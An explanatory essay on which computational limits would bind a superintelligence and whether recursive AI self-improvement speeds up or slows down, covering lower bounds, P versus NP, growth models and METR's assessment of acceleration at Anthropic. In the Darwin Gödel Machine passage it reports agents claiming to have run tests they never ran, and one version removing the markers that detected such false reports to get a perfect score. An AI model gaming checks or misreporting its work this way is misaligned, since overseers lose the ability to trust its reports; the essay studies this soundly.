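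A direct answer can still make sense for a small job. Suppose a model can answer a question in 10 tokens or write a 500-token program to do it. The program saves tokens only after about 50 uses. Even calling an existing calculator takes a few tokens, so it saves nothing on a single easy sum. Programs are worthwhile when each call does a lot of computation, when the same problem keeps coming up, or when someone needs a guarantee that the answer is right.

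A capable general system would therefore have good reason to write specialised algorithms and call them. People might stop designing algorithms, and might not know which ones the system was using, but it would still be using them. The system would also need algorithms to run at all, since producing each token consists largely of matrix multiplication.

### Tasks without an exact specification

This reasoning assumes that someone can state the problem exactly. Nobody can write down a rule for deciding which photographs show a pedestrian or which translation of a poem is best. Levin's search would have no way to check answers to such tasks, and Hutter says that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems.

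General systems have replaced the most hand-designed methods in tasks such as recognising images and sorting text. In 2005, a leading way to find people in photographs was to count the directions of the edges in each small patch of an image, using a recipe that researchers had designed. A separate statistical method sorted documents into topics by the words that tend to occur together. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks for particular kinds of data replaced such methods, and how a single design, the transformer, can now do all these tasks. No exact algorithm existed for recognising a pedestrian, so the networks did not have to match one's efficiency or guarantees.

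Models that share a common design can still be separate systems. ECMWF's trained weather model uses general learning methods, but it only forecasts the weather. Specialised networks like this can be smaller and cheaper than a model that also does unrelated tasks, so even where trained models outperform other algorithms, there may be many trained models rather than one.

Many everyday tasks combine a vague request with an exact problem. A hospital manager who asks for a fair rota has not said what "fair" means. A general model could propose rules, such as no more than two night shifts a week, and ask whether they match what the manager wants. Once the rules are settled, a scheduling algorithm can search for a rota that satisfies all of them, and a simple program can check the result. If the model has misunderstood the manager, the rota can satisfy every rule and still not be what the manager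 wanted.

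## Which limits would hold for any intelligence?

Even a superintelligence can't write a program that mathematicians have proved impossible. However, many of the limits that computer scientists cite are unproven beliefs, and AI systems refuted several of them in 2026. Even a proven limit may cover less than it seems to, because it usually applies only to the kind of algorithm specified in the proof.

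### Sorting by comparisons

The proof that no comparison-based sorting method can have a better growth rate than merge sort takes four steps:

1. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. Three items can arrive in six orders.
2. Each order needs a different rearrangement, so the algorithm has to tell all n! orders apart.
3. A comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons have at most 2^k combinations of results.
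4. If the algorithm always finishes within k comparisons, 2^k must therefore be at least n!, which means that k is at least log₂(n!).

With three items, two comparisons have only four combinations of results, too few for six orders, so some lists need a third comparison.

Sorting one million items by comparing them takes at least log₂(n!), or about 18.49 million, comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort never needs more than 18.95 million, so a superintelligence could reduce the worst case by at most about 2.5%. It could still write a faster program, since the limit applies only to the number of comparisons. It could also save more comparisons on lists that are partly in order. Confirming that a million items are already sorted takes 999,999 comparisons.

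The bound doesn't apply to radix sort, because radix sort never compares two items. To sort 32, 17 and 12, it first puts the numbers into bins by their last digit, which gives 32, 12, 17. It then bins them by their first digit, keeping the order within each bin, which gives 12, 17, 32. A computer can sort a million 32-bit numbers this way in two passes, with 65,536 bins in each. Step 3 of the proof doesn't cover this method, because choosing a bin has 65,536 possible results and a comparison has only two. The method suits short numbers best, because every extra 16 bits adds a pass.

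A lower bound applies only to algorithms that use the operations its model allows and produce the output it requires. Claude's 3SUM algorithm beat a proven n² bound by using operations outside that bound's model. Duan and colleagues beat Dijkstra's algorithm by not sorting the points, since the problem doesn't require them to be in order.

Reading the input is harder to avoid. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and an algorithm that skips a link might miss the one with the lowest weight. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Khanna, Putterman and Song have found a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas. No later algorithm can have a better growth rate,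 though ignoring constants, the previous record was already within a factor of about four for any network that could exist.

### Questions that no program can always answer

There are problems that no algorithm can solve, however long it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved this for the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop on a given input or run for ever.

Suppose a program, Halts, could always correctly determine whether any given program stops on a given input. We could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program P and uses Halts to check whether P stops when given its own code as input. Contrary runs for ever if P would stop, and stops if P would run for ever. When given its own code, Contrary therefore stops exactly when it runs for ever, which is a contradiction, so Halts cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on how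 Halts works, so it applies to any AI system that runs on a computer.

In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. Sorting every list correctly is one example. If a correct sorting program is changed to run another program P first, it still sorts correctly exactly when P stops. A perfect test for sorting programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

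Rice's theorem rules out a perfect evaluator for arbitrary code, but a checker can still handle most programs and give up on the rest. A computer can also easily find out whether a program stops within a billion steps by running it for that many steps. An AI system that designs an algorithm can also write a proof that the algorithm is correct, which Lean can check. The theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle to judging other people's code than to designing good code. A system that redesigns itself could likewise choose among successors whose behaviour it can prove, though it might have to reject better ones that it can't.

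### How far files can shrink

Lossless compression makes a file smaller while letting a program restore it exactly. No lossless method can shorten every file. There are 1,024 possible files of ten bits but only 1,023 shorter ones, counting the empty file, so at least two of the originals would have to share a compressed version.

Compression works because some files are more likely than others. Suppose a weather station sends "sun" half the time, "cloud" a quarter of the time, and "rain" and "snow" an eighth each. Giving each message two bits is wasteful. With the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average falls to 1.75 bits. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that no lossless code can have an average below

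−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

bits per message, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of independent messages. For this station the formula gives exactly 1.75, so a superintelligence couldn't improve the code.

Real data leave more room for better compression, because nobody knows the true probabilities. If today's weather depends on yesterday's, a program that takes this into account can record the weather in fewer bits. The same applies to text, where a letter takes one bit if the program assigned it probability 1/2 and four bits if it assigned it 1/16. A system that predicts English better than today's models could compress it further, down to a limit that people can only estimate.

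A file can also have a short description that is hard to find. The first billion digits of π look random, so an ordinary compressor can't get them much below 415 megabytes, yet a program of a few lines can print them. A superintelligence might recognise many more such patterns than people do. But no program can find the shortest description of every file, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. Shannon's formula doesn't cover methods that discard detail, which most photo and video formats use.

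### The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4

An AI system has now proved that one of its own records cannot be beaten. In October 2026, OpenAI showed that matrix multiplication methods with exponent 9/4 exist, and on 24 November it proved that no lower exponent is possible. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that earlier lower bounds were only a constant factor above n², such as 2.5n², so they could not rule out an exponent of 2. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2.

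The theorem covers arithmetic circuits, which combine the matrix entries and some constants in a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. A circuit's outputs must equal the matrix product as formulas, so that they are correct for any input numbers.

The proof is by contradiction and uses a different problem, testing whether all the words in a list are different. It concerns networks that perform this test using small parts, each of which handles at most three bits. One half of the proof shows that such networks have a minimum size per bit of input, which rises slowly with the length of the words. The other half shows that a multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress the networks repeatedly until they were smaller than this minimum, so no such method exists.

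The number 9/4 comes from the geometry of the compression step. The proof uses quantities that behave like distances between the places where the matrices' three indices (row, column and the one they share) are stored. In the critical case, arms of equal length join these three places, which gives a ratio of 9/4.

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes the exponent for circuits without division. The written paper also allows division. Maier considers this a small difference because Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed two separate checking programs on 5 December. The audit also found that the Lean proof contains its own argument for the minimum cost of the networks, whereas the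 written paper cites companion manuscripts for it.

An AI system set the record for matrix multiplication and, seven weeks after publishing it, proved that no arithmetic circuit can have a lower exponent. A superintelligence could not lower the exponent further within this model, but it might still find much better practical methods. The paper's minimum for matrices with 10,000 rows is 500 million multiplications or divisions, though this figure has not been checked in Lean. Strassen's method would need roughly 170 billion, about 340 times as many, and nobody knows how much of that gap a usable program could close. A program could also use operations outside the model, as radix sort does. For matrices of 0s and 1s, for example, it can look up the products of small blocks in a table.

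Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the lower bound than by the value, because he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. The same evening, OpenAI released matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform, showing that the number of steps grows essentially as n√(log n) for circuits built from linear operations. The power of log n has therefore fallen from 0.999 in mid-October to 1/2, and it cannot fall further in that model.

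### When a believed limit falls

For most problems, computer scientists have no strong lower bound and rely on hardness hypotheses. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow defended this practice. He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in some of the hypotheses but thought researchers were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

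Ten years later, AI systems refuted the 3SUM, APSP and Exponential Time Hypotheses. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that refuting the last of these also refuted a stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of Fortnow's examples in 2016.

Another of those examples, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's October release included a proof, which Lean has checked. One consequence concerns the problem of choosing as few points in a network as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. A simple method, which repeatedly takes a link with neither end chosen and chooses both, never picks more than twice as many points as necessary. The conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed ratio below 2, unless P equals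 NP. Bill Gasarch, who had believed all four hypotheses, wrote on Computational Complexity that he had been right about one of them.

These results weaken any argument that a superintelligence could not solve some problem quickly because a fast algorithm would contradict a hardness hypothesis. People's failure to refute these hypotheses is weak evidence about what a more capable system could do.

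Refuting the hypotheses also undermines conclusions that rested on them. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another, and the textbook method for computing it takes about n² steps. Researchers had shown that a substantially faster method would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, and took this as evidence that none existed. That evidence is gone now that the hypothesis is known to be false. But the refutation doesn't supply a faster method, because the reduction turns a faster algorithm for edit distance into one for satisfiability, not the reverse.

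A sceptic may need only a weaker claim, though. Gasarch suggests replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the conjecture that, for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. If c were 1/2, the hardest formulas with a million variables would still take around 2^1000 steps. A sceptic can accept all the results of 2026 and still say that no computer will solve every large formula, as long as the argument doesn't rely on the exact exponent.

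### Where P versus NP stands

The most important unproved limit is that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, in that a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for all of them.

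By early December 2026, nobody had settled whether P equals NP, but AI systems had settled an algebraic version of the question. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, checked in Lean, that VP differs from VNP.

The difference between these classes comes down to two similar formulas. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both formulas multiply one entry from each row and column, for every possible choice of entries, and add up the products. The only difference is that the determinant gives some products a minus sign. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that the determinant of a 30 × 30 matrix takes about 9,000 multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent take more than a billion.

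VP contains the families of formulas that arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute, and the determinant is one of them. VNP also contains sums over exponentially many cases, such as the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not in VP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound, which is that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs a circuit of size at least

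2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

where Ω hides a constant factor. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, this equals n raised to the power (log₂ n)^(1/3). The power grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but for a matrix with a million rows it is only about 2.7. The best known methods take around 2^n steps, so the proof leaves room for enormous improvements.

It also doesn't show that P differs from NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that an arithmetic circuit has to produce the right formula for all numbers, while an ordinary program can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way, which gives it far more scope for shortcuts. Fortnow illustrates the difference with the problem of checking whether a circuit always gives zero. A quick random test can determine this for an arithmetic circuit in VP, but the corresponding question for circuits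 of logical operations is as hard as any problem in NP.

*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) also lists three of the proven obstacles to some kinds of proof. One of them, relativization, rules out settling P versus NP with any argument that would still work if every program could consult the same outside source of answers, because some such sources would make P equal to NP and others would make them different. Turing's halting proof is an argument of this kind. Its central trick is diagonalization, which means building something that disagrees with every candidate. Both VP proofs end with a version of diagonalization, and Aaronson thinks this should get them past another of the three obstacles, natural proofs.

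Experts disagree about how close we are to settling P versus NP. Fortnow wrote on 24 November that an answer was far out of reach for people and machines, and on 3 December still advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. But Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". His confidence that P differs from NP had changed very little, dropping from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted and returning to 96% after the VP proofs. Fortnow's reasons are more specific, since they concern what the new methods can't handle. However, AI results have contradicted his 2016 forecast about the hardness hypotheses.

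A result inside the 9/4 proof gives Aaronson some further support. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the part about lists of different words also applies to ordinary logic circuits. It implies that such circuits need more than a constant number of gates per bit, by a factor of some small power of log n. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were all linear. *Go Check Yourself* has since checked in Lean that the bound carries over. Proving P ≠ NP through circuits would require a bound larger than every polynomial, so this is a very early step. As an illustration, Zamir said that a chance of 1% the day before might now be 5%.

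Either answer to the P versus NP question would change less in practice than the question's fame suggests. If P equals NP, Levin's universal search already solves satisfiable formulas in polynomial time, but far too slowly to be useful. If P differs from NP, the hardest cases have no polynomial-time algorithm, but many real cases are much easier. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will beat conflict-driven clause learning. Practical satisfiability programs use this method to learn a new rule from each dead end in the search.

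Encryption is more exposed, because an encryption algorithm becomes obsolete as soon as someone can break it quickly. Its security usually depends on a few particular problems being hard, and a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't show that they are. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that AI has not yet publicly broken any widely used modern encryption. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back at least one major result in this area, but he does not know exactly what it is.

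## Does a system that improves itself speed up or slow down?

Nobody has proved how far the methods that train AI systems can improve, so the known lower bounds don't help much in predicting how long self-improvement could last. A system that improves itself speeds up if each improvement helps further research more than enough to offset that research getting harder. Otherwise it slows down, though it may still improve a great deal. AI was clearly speeding up AI research by late 2026, but the measurements fit either outcome.

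### Systems that rewrite themselves

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving system called the Gödel machine. It runs two programs at once, one that works on the machine's task and one that searches for proofs about the machine itself. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the current code, the goal and the surroundings. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would earn more expected reward than carrying on with the current code, the machine makes the change. Carrying on would include looking for a better rewrite, so the proof also shows that waiting for one would not earn more expected reward. The machine can rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

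The need for proof has kept this design theoretical. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, usable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to pass up some good rewrites. Searching for proofs is also very slow, for the same reason as the search in Hutter's algorithm. AI systems that can prove hard theorems would help with the search, but they would not supply the axioms. To prove that a new network design translates better, the machine would need a formal description of what people will ask it to translate and which translations they will like. Engineers have no such description, so they train the old and new designs and compare the results.

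Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system improves a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it look at tasks it failed, then edit its own code. If the new agent still works, it goes into the archive with its benchmark score. After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of a set of real software bugs, up from 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, with exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

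Many of the changes were ones a good programmer might make, such as replacing a few lines at a time instead of rewriting whole files. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, the gains levelled off sooner. This is modest evidence of recursive self-improvement, because the later agents seem to have been better at improving agents. The underlying language model stayed the same, which limited how far the process could go. When the researchers asked the system to stop agents from reporting tests they had never run, one version cheated by removing the markers used to detect these false reports, and got a perfect score.

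Other systems have improved the way AI learns. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and a learning rule determines how the agent's network changes after each batch of experience. People had designed these rules by hand. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a second network as the rule. It takes an agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. An outer training process adjusts the second network to increase the reward agents earn when they learn from it. The rule, called DiscoRL, beat the existing hand-designed rules on 57 Atari games and also did well on games that weren't used to discover it. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that AI can search a larger space of learning-algorithm configurations than researchers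 could explore by hand.

DiscoRL is therefore a machine-made algorithm that beat human-designed ones within AI itself. But people designed the process that found it, and DiscoRL did not improve that process.

AlphaEvolve came closer to a closed loop, because it uses Gemini models and its new kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving is small compared with ordinary progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better software cuts the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a 1% saving takes about three days.

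*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found that nearly all of them studied systems that improve against a fixed, external test. Systems improved most where the test was most reliable, as in code and mathematics. Hardly any papers studied a system that also changes its own standard of what counts as better.

### When growth speeds up

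A 1% saving can lead to further savings if Google spends the freed computing time on research. As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the outcome depends on a ratio, here the percentage gain in efficiency for each 1% of extra research. The follow-on gains die out if this ratio is below 1 and never shrink if it is 1 or more.

Researchers call this ratio the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. A growth model borrowed from economics shows how r affects speed. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given computer can do, and let L be the research input. The model is

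rate of improvement in A = c × A^(1−β) × L^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

The condition for acceleration takes three steps:

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × L^λ ÷ A^β.
2. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling its efficiency doubles the research it can do, so L is proportional to A.
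3. Putting A in place of L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β).

The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Suppose L grows at a steady rate. The growth rate of A becomes constant only when L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. Each doubling of L then brings λ/β doublings of A, and this ratio is r.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take:

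| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

With r = 2, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real system can grow without limit, and Genewein and colleagues expect friction to turn the curve into an S shape well before then. They add that nobody knows when friction would set in for AI research.

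With r = 0.5, the software's efficiency rises by the same amount each year and reaches 11 times its starting level after ten years. In the same model, a fixed group of people working without AI would raise it 4.6-fold in that time. A self-improving system can therefore slow down, with each doubling taking longer than the last, and still make far more progress than people would alone.

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that r stays constant, that AI does all the research, and that an improvement is useful the moment someone finds it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, relaxes the last assumption with a similar threshold:

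R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, σ is how quickly further progress gets harder, and χ is the fraction of the potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment. Small improvements build on themselves if R is above 1. If all of the gain survives, R equals r in the simpler model, because a corresponds to λ and σ to β. But if a ÷ σ is 1.25 and only 70% of the gain survives, R is 0.875 and the self-improvement loop fades.

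The delay before an improvement feeds back into research also limits how fast a lead can grow. Burtsev assumes, for illustration, that this delay is six months. With R = 1.5, a small lead could then double no faster than about every ten months, however much research the system did. To go faster, the system would have to shorten its development cycle or raise R.

Burtsev also argues that R can rise above 1 and later fall below it, as progress within a research approach gets harder. A new approach could start another burst of progress. If laboratories learn enough from one another, R can be above 1 for the field as a whole even when it is below 1 for each laboratory.

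In Burtsev's simulations, superintelligence arrives 72 years after human-level AI if there is no feedback. Weak feedback that never crosses the threshold shortens the gap to 53 years, and the strongest feedback tested shortens it to less than six months. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate different outcomes, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ well enough to say which applies.

### Why returns might diminish

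The philosopher David Thorstad argues in detail for a slowdown in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). To reach superintelligence, a self-improving system would have to grow fast over many rounds of improvement. Few processes grow like that for long, so Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence, and finds the arguments of Chalmers and others too weak. Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Researchers use up the easy ideas first. A process with several necessary steps can go only as fast as its slowest step allows. Chips and energy are limited, and in chess and other fields, huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance.

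These are good reasons to expect the growth to end, but they do not show that it would end soon. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, which may be enough to build a system far better than people at designing algorithms, even if r then falls below 1.

The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. In the growth model, this shows that β is above 0, but not that r is below 1. Over those four decades or so, the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times while the research effort doubled about four times, so r was around 5. For the US economy as a whole, where progress also got harder, the same paper implies an r of about 0.3, which is below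 the threshold of 1.

Estimates for software lie closer to 1. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI, 2024) puts r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a middle estimate of 1.2 for AI software as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers both a fast explosion and a steady slowdown.

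When r is near the threshold, which side it falls on makes a dramatic difference only after many doublings. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the first five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, take about four years if r is 1.2 and a little over seven if r is 0.8.

### Whether experiments need more computers

The most serious objection to these estimates is that they credit researchers with some progress that came from extra computing power. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and computing budgets grew in the years the estimates cover. A system that improves only its software would not get that extra computing power.

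Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if the computers stay the same, and ten times as fast if computing power also grows tenfold. If only the labour grows, r is multiplied by 0.55, so an estimate of 1.4 drops to about 0.8, below the threshold of 1. An estimate of r that assumes growing computing power would have to exceed about 1.8 for the loop to speed up through labour alone.

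One reply is that better software lets the same computers run more experiments. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many, which could restore much of the lost return. Better researchers may also choose more informative experiments and learn more from small ones. The outcome then depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Some training methods may show their advantage only in very large models, and a system with a fixed number of computers could not keep building larger models to test them.

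Some economists hold a stronger view, that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows with it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks recent progress at Anthropic rules this out, because research there roughly doubled in speed while, on Davidson's account, only the growth of labour accelerated. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could plausibly slow progress later.

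### What METR found at Anthropic

The evidence behind Davidson's claim comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had earlier struggled to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. Its randomised trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools. When METR repeated the study, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) thought AI was probably making developers faster by then, but considered its new data very weak evidence of how much. The developers who benefited most from AI were the most likely to decline, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure their time on each task.

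Counting lines of code is no more reliable. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied effective output per researcher had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that a line of code was worth as much as before, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

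Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then studied Anthropic from the inside. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

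The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
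| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

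Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The published case therefore rests mainly on the benchmark scores, which are better evidence that progress sped up than that AI caused the speedup.

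nostalgebraist (2024) suggested another possible cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, after the assessment appeared. OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from that kind of training a year later. This would explain why each company shows a single doubling in speed, and why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers.

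Tadepalli suggests that computing power for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out computing power for training as the cause, but researchers also use computers to run experiments. A company whose researchers got faster would have good reason to give them more computers, and when Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If this is right, much of the speed-up depended on extra hardware, which better software could not have supplied.

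### How much help a doubling requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out that if AI caused most of the acceleration, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress in AI comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half. If the contribution from computing power stays the same, the contribution from software has to triple to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and computers for experiments matter equally for software progress, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace requires an even larger speed-up in labour. Cotra estimates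 that it has to be about tenfold, close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally.

A tenfold increase in labour for a doubling of progress suggests that AI is already doing an enormous amount of useful research, but that diminishing returns and limited computing power offset much of the benefit. The estimate depends on its assumptions. It would be lower, for example, if researchers also got more computers, as Tadepalli suspects.

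The assessment cannot show whether r is above 1. Suppose AI suddenly doubles the research input in the growth model. With a starting doubling time of 12 months, the next three doublings would take 6, 4.2 and 3 months if r is 2, and 6, 12 and 24 months if r is 0.5. The first doubling takes six months in both cases, so a single jump in speed does not show which value of r is right. The faster pace has lasted about a year, which is some evidence that AI's contribution has kept growing, since a fixed contribution would achieve less and less. But the index does not separate better software from more computing power, and a clear answer would require measurements over several development cycles. Burtsev similarly argues that fast progress can occur below the threshold and that a system that has just crossed it may look unremarkable.

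### What OpenAI's agents could do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

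The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is rapid, but it does not mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many of the hardest. Even if agents instantly completed 46% of all the work and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would finish only 1.9 times as fast. At 79%, it would finish almost five times as fast. The work left to people limits the speed until AI can do that too, which is Thorstad's point about the slowest step.

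Choosing what to work on may be the slowest step. On 20 November, METR published an update to its test of the length of tasks AI can complete, adding tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially at some tasks. But when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of their designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

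Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is why AI systems have improved so quickly at coding and mathematics. But it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If AI remains poor at making such choices, faster coding will bring smaller and smaller gains. If it learns to make them well, researchers could hand the whole research process over to it, and the model in which AI does all the research would become realistic. The task results from 2026 cover too little of this kind of work to show which outcome is more likely.

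### Two forecasts from November 2026

Many forecasters underestimated the recent acceleration. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, well below METR's central estimate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

In Cotra's more dramatic forecast, better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner, so the speed-up grows. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the returns to research stay high enough to sustain the acceleration as easy improvements run out.

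Davidson is more cautious about that condition. The METR assessment persuaded Davidson that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than expected, because AI already does more of the work, and is improving faster, than Davidson had realised. But Davidson thinks it "could go either way" whether progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. Even if it did not, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

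## Why do sceptics doubt that the gains would reach every field?

Faster AI research would produce better AI systems, but those systems would not necessarily design better algorithms for hospitals, laboratories or finance ministries. The self-improvement argument assumes that skill at redesigning AI carries over to other fields, and current models give some reason to doubt this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, but says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, and still can't work as his video editor.

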